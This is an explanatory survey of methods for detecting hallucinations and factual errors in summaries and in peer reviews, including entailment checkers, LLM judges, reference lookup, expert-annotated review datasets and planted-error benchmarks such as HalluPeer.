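An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and outputs the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Developers usually train these models on pairs of single sentences. Early attempts to check summaries with them went badly, and one was only 52% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, found that much of the problem was the length of the input. In their example, a model received a whole document and a three-sentence summary, and gave a probability of 0.91 that the document supported the summary. But nothing in the document supported the third sentence. When they ran the model on each pair of sentences separately, it gave these support scores:

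| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simplest version of SummaC takes the highest score in each column and averages these scores, which gives 0.67. The low score for the third sentence shows where the problem is. The average is less useful for a long text. With 19 sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04, it would be 0.93.

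A more elaborate version, which uses all the scores in a column, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad summaries that the checker flags and the share of good ones that it passes. AlignScore, from 2023, applies the same highest-score rule to larger pieces. It cuts the document into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), takes the score of the best chunk for each sentence being checked, and averages those scores, according to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024).

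The rule works poorly for claims that something is absent from a paper. The main text of the spam paper might include the sentence "All our experiments use the commercial model," which could give the claim "The authors test no open-weight model" a support score of 0.9. The paragraph in Appendix B shows that the claim is false and would give it a score near zero, but the checker keeps only the 0.9.

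The rule also fails when the evidence is spread across several passages. If the authors report the results for each dataset in a separate section, no single passage supports "The classifier beats the older one on all three datasets." *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) notes more generally that a checker that scores passages independently can't detect a missing step in the reasoning or a conflict between passages.

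Entailment models are cheap to run. AlignScore, for example, costs around 20 cents for 13,000 claims. But Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues found that three models trained on general text did badly on claims from peer reviews.

### Small models trained to check facts

Developers can improve a checker's training while keeping its cost low. *MiniCheck (2024)* presents a checker whose training examples require it to combine sentences. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined, then wrote a document containing them. Leaving out one of these sentences produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim.

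For the spam paper, one sentence might be "In Appendix B, we replace the commercial model with Model X," and the other "Anyone can download the parameters of Model X." Together they show that the authors tested an open-weight model. Without the second sentence, a checker would have to already know that Model X is open-weight.

The best version of MiniCheck has 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model. Its balanced accuracy on ten collections of claims was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

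MiniCheck outputs a single score, and its developers count a claim as supported if the score is above 0.5. In training, they merged contradicted and open claims into one "unsupported" category. The checker therefore gives the same verdict to "The threshold is 0.5" and "Training took four days," so it can't apply a conservative definition.

"MiniCheck: Efficient Fact-Checking of LLMs on Grounding Documents" tested whether splitting claims into smaller facts before checking them helps. Splitting doubled the cost of GPT-4 to $212 and raised its balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points, while the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4 points. However, the test sentences mostly made factual claims. In reviews, splitting also separates factual claims from opinions.

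Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained *FaithLens*, a larger model with 8 billion parameters that explains its verdicts. They had another LLM write explanations for existing examples and discarded the examples where the verdict was wrong or the explanation was unhelpful. They then trained the model further, rewarding correct verdicts and explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict. This makes the explanations useful, but a persuasive explanation may still differ from the reason for the verdict. FaithLens gives only two verdicts, and it treats any claim that a reader cannot verify from the document as hallucinated.

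### LLM judges with the whole document

An LLM judge can receive the entire document, the claim and a definition of hallucination in one prompt. It can return any set of verdicts, with a reason and a quotation from the document. Users can switch from a broad definition to a conservative one by rewriting the prompt, without training a model.

The main drawback is cost. Si and colleagues paid $15.30 to check 1,200 claims with GPT-5.2, or about 1.3 cents each, and $0.10 to check the same claims with FaithLens. At the GPT-5.2 rate, checking 30 claims from each of the 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025 would cost about $29,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, since a conference paper is longer than most of the documents in that test.

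Judges also make mistakes on short and simple texts. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared their verdicts with a human annotator's on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. Even at a 10% error rate, a judge would get about 3 verdicts wrong in a review with 30 claims.

A judge can be more accurate with a few passages than with the whole document. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested the LLM o4-mini both ways on 500 claims taken from papers. Its accuracy was 86.6% with the whole paper and 90.4% with passages found by the best search method. The irrelevant text in long documents may explain the difference. As in the Peerispect test, though, every claim was true, so the result does not measure how well the judge catches false claims either way.

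### Results on summaries and document-based answers

The answer keys for these tests contain many errors. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 claims from 14 public datasets and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the models they ranked.

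They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. OpenAI's o1 model, with nine worked examples in its prompt, scored highest at 88.7 out of 100, while MiniCheck scored 81.2. The gap was wider on the CoverBench dataset, where o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3. CoverBench's claims require complex reasoning, often about tables, as do many claims in peer reviews.

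Two choices probably inflate these scores. The researchers first removed about 42% of the examples because an LLM classified the statement as ambiguous or impossible to verify on its own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." Reviews contain many sentences like that. People also rechecked labels only where at least one LLM's output differed from the label, so any mistakes that the LLMs shared with the original annotators remained.

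Si and colleagues used the cleaned labels for a comparison on 12 tasks, including news summaries, meeting summaries and answers based on retrieved documents:

| Checker | Kind | Average macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | Trained checker | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | LLM judge | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | LLM judge | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| o3 | LLM judge | 82.1 | $8.80 |
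| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | Trained checker | 80.7 | Not reported |
| AlignScore | Entailment-style model | 75.6 | Not reported |

The top two differ meaningfully only in cost. FaithLens scored between 79.0 and 92.4 on the individual tasks, so a user can't assume that an average of 86 will hold for a new kind of document.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues gave whole news articles and their summaries to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' verdicts matched 86% to 89% of the existing labels in two collections. For SummEval, the larger collection, this is less impressive than it looks, because only 18.4% of the summaries contained a hallucination, so a checker that flagged nothing would have matched 81.6% of the labels.

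Two of the researchers then re-examined cases where the models disagreed with the labels. When both models disagreed with the label, the researchers agreed with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other. Some of the original labels were clearly wrong. But the researchers could see the models' reasons while they decided, and a well-written reason may have swayed them.

The articles in these collections averaged fewer than 400 words, a small fraction of a conference paper's length. Lin and colleagues found that specialised checkers applied to whole peer reviews did little better than guessing.

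### Methods that compare sampled answers

Some hallucination detectors don't use a document. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, has a language model respond to the same prompt several times and checks whether a statement in the first response agrees with the others. The idea is that details the model makes up will vary more between responses than facts it has learned. Min, Krishna and colleagues describe SelfCheckGPT as a way to find factual errors without any source of knowledge.

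Semantic entropy, from 2024, groups the responses by meaning and measures how spread out they are. In its simplest form, if $p_k$ is the share of responses in group $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose someone gives an LLM only the main text of the spam paper and asks ten times whether the authors test an open-weight model. It answers "no" every time. All ten answers are in one group, so $H = 0$, the lowest possible value, even though the answer is wrong about the paper.

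Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the paper's most serious weakness and gets ten different answers, all accurate. The entropy of the answers, $H$, is then $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, the highest possible value for ten responses. A detector that relies on $H$ would flag these correct criticisms as suspect.

Both methods measure how consistent a model is, and neither compares a claim with the document. If the prompt includes the document, inconsistent answers can be a useful warning that the model's interpretation of it is uncertain. Sampling also takes several times as much computation as generating one response, as *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes. To check a finished review, the checker would ideally have the model and prompt that produced it, and if a person wrote the review, there is no model to sample from.

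### Looking up references

Some claims must be checked against sources other than the document. Suppose the invented paper cites an article by Smith and Doe that does not exist. A reviewer who writes "The authors build on Smith and Doe" has described the paper correctly, so a checker with only the paper will pass the claim. To find the fabrication, the checker must search publication databases for the article. It must also search for any reference that a reviewer cites to show that the work is not new.

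GPTZero, a company that sells AI detectors, checked the references in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Its software searches the web and academic databases for each reference's authors, title, venue and link (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). It flags references that it can't find or that match a real paper only in part. Employees then checked every flag by hand.

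Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed the resulting list of 100 fabricated references and sorted them by main fault. The references came from 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned.

| Type | Number | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | No part of the reference matches a real work |
| Partial corruption | 27 | It mixes real and false details, such as a real title with the wrong authors |
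| Hijacked identifier | 4 | Its link or identification number leads to a different paper |
| Placeholder | 2 | It contains unfilled template text, such as "Firstname Lastname" |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | It has a plausible title for the field, but no such work exists |

Ansari also gave each reference a second fault. In 29 cases this was a hijacked identifier, which links to a real but different work, so a checker that tests only whether a link works would miss some fabrications. The boundaries between types are uncertain because Ansari sorted all the references alone. The types also overlap, since a totally fabricated reference usually has a plausible title too, and semantic hallucination was the second fault in 63 cases.

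One reference had already appeared in an early version of another team's paper. Ansari suggests that an LLM learned it there, though an author could also have copied it directly. Finding a reference in another paper's bibliography does not prove that the work exists.

Calling a reference fabricated because a search didn't find it is another claim of absence. Databases have gaps, especially for old or obscure sources, which is why GPTZero had people check the flags. A reference that includes a journal, volume and page numbers is easier to refute, because the contents list of that volume is complete. By GPTZero's own figure, its software is more than 99% accurate, but checking flags by hand can't reveal fabrications that the software missed.

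The NeurIPS board replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. That could well explain many of the 27 partly corrupted references, but it is less convincing for the 66 that match nothing.

Finding a cited work in a search shows only that the work exists. To find out whether it supports the claim it is cited for, a checker has to obtain the work and compare the two.

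## Expert annotation of errors in reviews

To test a checker on reviews, researchers need claims that somebody has already judged. Several teams have asked experts to read reviews alongside the papers and label the reviewers' errors. The error rates they found vary from 2.5% to 26.4%, mainly because the experts answered different questions about different units of text.

### Who judged what

This line of work began with the ReviewCritique collection, presented in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang et al., 2024). It covers 100 papers on natural language processing (NLP) submitted to ICLR or NeurIPS between 2020 and 2023, half of which were accepted. Two annotators independently went through each of the 380 human reviews of these papers sentence by sentence, marking each deficient sentence and explaining what was wrong with it. They first had to read the submission, all its reviews, the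 authors' rebuttal and the area chair's assessment. All 40 annotators had published several first-author papers at leading NLP conferences, and 15 had served as area chairs.

Du and colleagues also had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus write reviews for 20 of the papers, 60 in all. They gave these reviews to a separate group of annotators without telling them that LLMs had written the reviews.

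The label "deficient" covers factual errors and misinterpretations, as well as sentences that are offensive, offer nothing constructive or criticise without evidence. Under these rules, "This work misses some related work" is deficient even if it is true.

For ReviewScore, Ryu and colleagues asked whether each weakness or question in a review was misinformed. They recruited 15 graduate students in AI and divided them by research interest into five groups of three. Each group chose eight papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. An LLM divided the reviews into points and rebuilt the arguments as premises and conclusions, and then all three members of a group scored the same points. The students spent 244 hours on the work and found that 15.2% of weaknesses and 26.4% of questions were misinformed. The full collection has 657 points and 1,748 premises, but 84 of the points come from a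 pilot on five papers outside the main 40. The pilot's annotators had written some of those five papers.

The largest effort outside computer science is PeerReview Bench, introduced in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that surveyed ICML reviewers). In this study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours annotating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers, and the rest came from AI agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could open supplementary files and code and search the web, and each could make at most five criticisms per paper.

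The scientists had to answer the question "Is the main point of the criticism correct and clearly stated?" The instructions told them to choose "Not Correct" if they had the slightest doubt about any part of it. A vague or unreasonable criticism could therefore be marked "Not Correct" even if it contained nothing false.

All three teams worked from papers as first submitted. This matters because authors often add what a reviewer asks for. If Appendix B had been added to the invented spam paper only after a reviewer complained, the complaint would look false when checked against the published version, although it was fair when written.

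CLAIMCHECK, a 2025 collection by Ou, Walden and colleagues, also has annotations of weaknesses in reviews. Ryu and colleagues class it as a test of whether a weakness is grounded in the paper, not of whether it is factually correct. A weakness can be grounded but factually wrong. For example, "The threshold of 0.5 is too high" refers to a specific choice in the spam paper that a reader can easily identify, but it gives the wrong number.

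### Human and AI reviewers compared

Du and colleagues found at least one deficient sentence in every AI review and in 72% of the human ones. Overall, 14.0% of sentences in the AI reviews were deficient, compared with 6.3% in the human reviews. Most of that gap comes from problems other than factual errors. The most common fault in the AI reviews, at 30% of deficient sentences, was asking for experiments or analyses beyond the paper's scope.

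Du and colleagues also sorted the deficient sentences into detailed types. ReviewFact later treated four of these types as factual errors: misunderstanding, neglect, unstated statement and inaccurate summary. The four types account for 346 sentences in the human reviews and about 55 in the AI reviews, which is about nine factual errors per ten reviews in both cases.

PeerReview Bench shows a similar pattern. The table combines the benchmark's labels with figures from Song and colleagues, who worked out which of the incorrect criticisms were factual errors.

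| Collection and label | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| ReviewCritique: any deficiency | 6.3% of 11,376 sentences | 14.0% of 1,611 sentences |
| ReviewCritique: four factual types | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| PeerReview Bench: not correct | 9.4% of 1,930 criticisms | 15.5% of 1,029 criticisms |
| PeerReview Bench: factual error | At least 2.1% | At least 2.4% |

The last row gives minimums because Song and colleagues could classify only the criticisms for which a scientist had written an explanation. If the scientists explained their verdicts more often for one kind of reviewer, the comparison is also biased.

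The totals in ReviewCritique are similar, but the kinds of error differ. Human reviewers misunderstood or overlooked something in 2.7% of their sentences, compared with 2.2% for the LLMs. But the annotators found statements with no basis in the paper in about 17 of the 1,611 AI sentences and only 2 of the 11,376 human ones. A conservative definition like the one in Sem-Detect, which covers invented content but not misreadings, would probably make these AI reviews look far worse than the human ones, while the ReviewFact definition makes them look about equal. Seventeen sentences is not many, though, and some of the difference may come from the annotators, since different people labelled the two sets.

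Kim and colleagues compare the AI agents with the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. On average, 92.3% of the best reviewer's criticisms were correct, compared with 79.1% of the worst reviewer's and between 81.9% and 86.2% of the three agents'. The scientists chose the best and worst reviewers after scoring the individual criticisms, so some of the gap between the two human figures results from that selection. The labelling was also almost certainly not blind, because the AI criticisms had a distinctive format of claims followed by quotations.

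The scientists also wrote comments about the AI reviewers. Of the 260 comments that described a weakness, 54 said that the AI did not know what was normal in the field, and 46 said that it was too harsh or asked for too much. Another 37 said that it had claimed something was missing when it was in the paper. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air quality in China for not correcting for climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution. The expert replied that lines 489 to 496 of the paper describe this correction.

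Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to limited memory, because an agent that has read more than it can hold summarises the earlier material and loses details. They list this among the weaknesses that human reviewers do not share, but ReviewCritique suggests that humans make similar errors. Its annotators found 140 sentences in human reviews that overlooked something stated in the paper, nearly a fifth of all the deficient human sentences. Human reviewers may make the same false complaints for different reasons.

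### One definition for three collections

Song and colleagues built ReviewFact by relabelling ReviewCritique, ReviewScore and PeerReview Bench under a single definition of factual error. The dataset has 9,267 comments on 217 papers. They added no new reviews, and nobody read the papers in full for the relabelling, so the labels depend on the original experts' judgments.

| Field | Reviewers | Comments | Factual errors | Share |
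|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | Human | 6,061 | 278 | 4.6% |
| NLP | AI | 405 | 30 | 7.4% |
| Machine learning | Human | 216 | 46 | 21.3% |
| Natural science | Human and AI | 2,585 | 65 (40 human, 25 AI) | 2.5% |

The share for NLP as a whole is 4.8%. The differences between fields are weak evidence of which reviewers are more careful, because the conversion worked differently for each collection.

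For the NLP reviews, Song and colleagues kept the sentences that annotators had marked as reliable and those with one of the four factual types of deficiency. They dropped sentences with other deficiencies, very short fragments, and sentences that only summarise the paper or list its strengths. This removed about three-quarters of the AI sentences but less than half of the human ones, which is why the AI error rate rose from 3.4% in ReviewCritique to 7.4% in their data. The 7.4% figure is more relevant to an author answering criticisms, and the 3.4% figure to someone reading the whole review.

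The same step changed the mix of errors. ReviewFact's NLP comments include 149 misunderstandings, 145 cases of neglect, 8 unstated statements and 6 inaccurate summaries. The original counts included about 19 unstated statements and 44 inaccurate summaries. A checker could therefore do well on these comments and still be poor at catching inaccurate summaries.

The machine learning share is high because Song and colleagues kept only weaknesses with supporting reasons and counted a weakness as an error if any of its premises scored below 3. They also excluded weaknesses whose lowest premise score was exactly 3, which removed many doubtful cases that would otherwise have counted as correct.

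In natural science, the scientists judged 315 comments incorrect but explained only 178 of those judgments. GPT-5.5 read each explanation and classified 65 of the errors as factual. Song and colleagues left out the 137 comments without explanations. If the same proportion of those were factual errors, there would be about 50 more, and the share would rise from 2.5% to about 4.4%, close to the NLP figure. This is only a guess, since scientists may have been more likely to write an explanation when they could point to a line in the paper.

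### How well the experts agreed

Du and colleagues had a senior expert settle disagreements between the two annotators, but they report no measure of how often the two agreed.

Ryu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle three labellers and ordered scores. The students first scored every point independently. They then rechecked points where their scores differed by two or more, without seeing one another's labels, and changed only clear mistakes. Alpha still ranged from 0.25 to 0.66 across the five groups, with a median of 0.49. In the two groups with the lowest agreement, most of the disagreement came from one member in each group whose research was further from the papers. Median agreement was highest for questions, at 0.55, and lowest for weaknesses without supporting reasons, at 0.39. One real example of such a weakness is "The experimental findings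 in this paper are somewhat trivial", and it is hard to see what in a paper could confirm or refute that.

Factual errors seem easier to agree on than other faults. In an earlier exercise, three students rated reviews of ten papers by whatever criteria they liked. When one called a point out of scope, minor or unclear, the other two usually disagreed. But when one said that a reviewer had misunderstood the paper or asked something it already answered, at least one other usually agreed.

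In PeerReview Bench, a second scientist labelled 908 of the criticisms, and the two agreed on correctness for 85.8% of them. Kappa was only 0.28, which is poor. Kim and colleagues prefer another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.82, or almost perfect by the usual labels. The two differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. If both experts call a share $\pi$ of the criticisms incorrect, the estimates are

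$$p_e^{\kappa} = \pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2 \qquad\qquad p_e^{\text{AC1}} = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

A value of about 0.11 for $\pi$ fits the published figures. Chance agreement is then 0.80 for kappa and 0.20 for AC1, so the same 85.8% agreement looks barely better than chance under kappa but excellent under AC1.

The low number is more informative about errors. With $\pi$ at 0.11, both experts would have called a criticism incorrect in about 4% of cases, and they disagreed in 14%. When one expert called a criticism incorrect, the other would have agreed only a little over a third of the time. AC1 is high because both experts accepted most of the criticisms. Only one annotator was assigned to each of 55 of the 82 papers, so a second scientist might well have rejected many of the "incorrect" labels.

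Agreement was higher in the check on ReviewFact's natural-science labels. On the 178 explained comments, the two team members had a kappa of 0.70 with each other, and of 0.76 and 0.77 with GPT-5.5. 47 comments were labeled factual by both members and 71 by at least one, so GPT-5.5's total of 65 is within the range of the human labels.

However, the two team members opened the paper only if the scientist's explanation was not enough, and GPT-5.5 did not see the paper. The kappas therefore show that people and GPT-5.5 interpret an expert's explanation in much the same way, but not that the expert was right about the paper.

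### Comments that mix true and false premises

Two annotators can agree on what a paper says and still score a comment about it differently. Suppose a reviewer of the spam paper writes, "The authors use only three datasets and no open-weight model, so the results may not hold elsewhere." The number of datasets is right, but the statement about open-weight models is false. An annotator who thinks the reviewer's argument rests mainly on the datasets might give the comment a 4 for "probably true", while one who thinks the missing model is the main point might give it a 2. Rereading the paper will not resolve this, because they disagree about what the reviewer was emphasizing.

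Unstated premises make this worse because annotators may not notice the same ones. Ryu and colleagues score each premise separately to avoid such disagreements, which has a large effect on the number of errors. When each comment is scored by its weakest premise, 46 of the 216 machine learning comments in ReviewFact (21%) are wrong. Song and colleagues used the students' overall ratings instead, and 16 of 296 comments (5%) were wrong. The comparison is rough because the two sets of comments are not identical, but the students still seem to have often accepted an argument as a whole despite rejecting one of its premises. Some of those premises may also be ones the LLM added to make the argument logically complete.

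The other collections handle comments that mix true and false claims less precisely. PeerReview Bench's rule about slight doubt should make the comment about datasets and open-weight models "Not Correct". ReviewCritique separates true claims from false ones only when the reviewer has put them in different sentences.

Annotators can still disagree when they score smaller pieces. One reviewer of ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and taking actions, asked whether ReAct could use self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common one. The paper combines ReAct with a separate method that uses self-consistency, but does not apply self-consistency to ReAct itself. Two students gave the question a 2, meaning the paper probably answers it, and the third gave it a 5, meaning it definitely does not. The final label was 2, so the question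 counts as misinformed, although the third student arguably had the better case.

### What the labels leave out

An error that every annotator overlooks is recorded in the data as a correct comment. The senior expert in ReviewCritique could settle disputes over sentences that an annotator had marked, but had no reason to check the unmarked ones. Annotators who read the rebuttal would also have been more likely to notice the errors that authors complained about. Authors mostly respond to weaknesses, and they have little reason to object when a reviewer credits them with something they did not do.

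Song and colleagues give a rough idea of how many labels are doubtful. Three annotators re-examined NLP comments on which the team's own checker had disagreed with the experts. The label was questionable in 20 of the 50 comments that the experts had called errors and the checker had rated as fairly safe. It was at fault in 5 of the 50 that the experts had called correct and the checker had ranked among the most suspicious tenth. These rates don't apply to the whole collection, because the annotators re-examined only disagreements. But if the 5 in 50 held for the roughly 600 comments labeled correct in that tenth, about 60 of them would have doubtful labels, compared with 308 known errors.

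The choice of papers also limits the results. The collections cover machine learning, NLP and the natural and health sciences, but not the social sciences or humanities. The students in the ReviewScore study chose the papers themselves, including ReAct and LoRA, a widely used way of adapting language models. Annotators can more easily call a sceptical reviewer misinformed when they already know that the method worked.

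Every paper in PeerReview Bench was eventually published, which may put AI reviewers at a disadvantage. In ReviewCritique, the four factual types account for 4.3% of AI sentences about accepted papers and 2.5% about rejected ones. For human reviewers, the figures are 2.7% for accepted papers and 3.5% for rejected ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the LLMs of the time criticised good and bad papers alike, so their criticisms were more often wrong about the good ones. ReviewCritique's AI reviews cover only 20 papers and were written by models that are now several generations old.

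## Experiments with errors inserted into reviews

Experts need a lot of time to find even a few errors in real reviews. The hundreds of hours that scientists spent on PeerReview Bench, for example, yielded only 65 identified factual errors. Researchers can get far more examples by planting errors themselves. They take a text that is probably correct, change part of it and record the change, so they know exactly which words are wrong. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which presents a test for hallucination detectors, similarly justifies planting errors on the grounds that natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to annotate.

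The drawback is that planted errors reflect the procedure that produced them. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of many such tests, warns that good results on planted errors may not carry over to errors models make on their own.

### Building HalluPeer

Lin and colleagues built HalluPeer from 12,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2019 and 2024, with 38,063 reviews. Their nine coarse types of hallucination, such as "number" and "hyperbole", were too vague to use as instructions for inserting errors, so the team had three LLMs separately divide each type into subtypes, then divide those again. For example, one branch runs from "number" to "year discrepancy" to "citation year substitution". The team used one model's tree as the base and kept an entry only if another model had produced a similar one. LLMs then picked out 434 pairs of entries that seemed to overlap, and people decided which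 to merge. The final tree has 265 nodes, including 205 end points that each describe one specific error.

Lin and colleagues next filtered the human reviews, because any errors already in them would then be labeled as correct. They had an LLM compare each review with the meta-review, in which the area chair explains the decision, and kept the review only if the area chair had clearly adopted its main argument. This selects for influence more than accuracy, because a false complaint about a missing experiment can persuade an area chair, and a reviewer with a convincing main argument can still get a number wrong. Lin and colleagues describe the filter as a heuristic and accept that it may bias the collection.

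An LLM then labelled each sentence by topic, such as novelty, evaluation or clarity, and checked which errors could be inserted into it. For example, a wrong number can only be inserted into a sentence that already contains a number. This produced 10.1 million sentence-error pairs, or about ten per sentence.

To insert an error, they gave the model Qwen3-32B a sentence with an instruction for what to change, and told it to leave the rest as it was. In a review of the invented spam paper, "The authors test on three datasets" might become "The authors test on five datasets." The same model then compared the two versions, and they discarded the new one if its meaning hadn't changed.

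### Results on whole reviews and single sentences

Lin and colleagues tested detectors on NeurIPS 2024 reviews in two ways. A detector had to say whether a whole review contained a hallucination, or whether a single sentence did. One of their measures is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of all four possible outcomes:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

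Here $TP$ is the number of errors the detector flags, $FN$ the number of errors it misses, $FP$ the number of correct items it flags and $TN$ the number of correct items it does not flag. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing gives about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. A detector that catches 80 of 100 false claims and wrongly flags 90 of 900 correct ones has an MCC of 0.56.

The first four detectors in the table are specialised checkers. The next three are prompted LLMs, the first of which also gets worked examples and retrieved passages. The last two are models that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on HalluPeer's examples.

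| Detector | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: F1 | Reviews: MCC | Sentences: accuracy | Sentences: F1 | Sentences: MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| True-NLI | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| seNtLI-style pipeline | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| RefChecker | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B with examples and retrieval | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
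| Qwen3-32B | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The published scores imply that about half of the test reviews and a third of the test sentences contained a planted error. Flagging every review would therefore give an F1 of 0.67, almost the same as GPT-5.2's 0.68. GPT-5.2 caught 89% of the altered reviews but also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones. A detector that flagged no sentences would be right about 66% of the time, more often than any of the four specialised checkers. This comparison is slightly unfair to the checkers, because the researchers set the checkers' cut-offs to maximise F1 rather than accuracy.

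Lin and colleagues suggest that models have trouble with whole reviews because a small error is hard to notice in a long, mostly correct text. This could explain why Llama-3.3-70B caught only 22% of the altered reviews, but not the results of GPT-5.2, whose mistakes were mostly false alarms. The unaltered reviews may well contain statements that the papers do not support. The model was supposed to flag such statements under the prompt's broad definition, so some of these false alarms could be correct.

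The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B is much better on both tasks, but errors are far more common in this test than in real reviews. Its scores imply that it catches 89% of the altered sentences and wrongly flags about 3% of the others. If only 1% of sentences contained an error, its precision at those rates would be about 23%.

### How much of the paper the judge needs

Lin and colleagues also varied the evidence they gave to an LLM judge, again Qwen3-32B. The judge received the whole paper, passages found by keyword search, or a passage chosen for its close match to the review text. For single sentences, the choice of evidence made almost no difference. With the best prompt, the MCC was 0.59 for the whole paper, 0.61 for the keyword search and 0.60 for the closely matching passage. With the other two prompts, it changed by no more than 0.01.

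The evidence given to the judge mattered more for whole reviews, especially with a prompt that told the judge to list the evidence for and against a statement before deciding. With this prompt, the MCC fell from 0.26 with the whole paper to 0.15 with the keyword search. The judge caught 77% of the altered reviews with the keyword search instead of 61%, but its false positive rate rose from about 35% to 63%. This is consistent with the judge treating claims as unsupported when the search missed the relevant passage.

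The small differences for sentences are harder to interpret. One passage may usually be enough to expose a planted error, or the judge may often recognise the error from the sentence alone. The most successful prompt told the judge to use examples of hallucination types and "world knowledge" as well as the retrieved passages.

### Which types of error are hard

In another test, Lin and colleagues told models that a sentence contained a hallucination and asked for its type. These are the F1 scores for single sentences:

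| Type | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Reasoning error | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Entity (wrong name or noun phrase) | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Temporal (wrong tense, time or degree of certainty) | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Overgeneralization | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Attribution failure | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Context-based meaning (misunderstood term) | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Hyperbole | 0.15 | 0.87 |
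| False concatenation (facts about different things mixed up) | 0.12 | 0.82 |

Every prompted model scored highest on wrong numbers. Hyperbole was among the hardest types, and no prompted model scored above 0.15 on it. These scores do not show which errors a checker would miss, because a model can detect an error but misclassify it.

The types also overlap. For example, Lin and colleagues class the real reviewer's false claim about beating the state of the art on every benchmark as hyperbole, but it would equally fit their definition of overgeneralization. A fine-tuned model can learn which label they prefer in such cases, but GPT-5.2 has to guess.

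### Planted errors that may not be errors

Neither the model that rewrites a sentence nor the model that checks the result is given the paper. The final filter shows only that the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one. It is easy to pass because, under its prompt, equivalence should be rare and any difference in emphasis, certainty or strength rules it out.

Many of the resulting sentences must be false, but not all. If the authors tested on three datasets, a reviewer who says "five" is wrong. But if the reviewer wrote, "The authors should test on three more datasets," and the model changes "three" to "five", the result is a more demanding request, not a false claim about the paper. It still passes the filter, since its meaning has changed.

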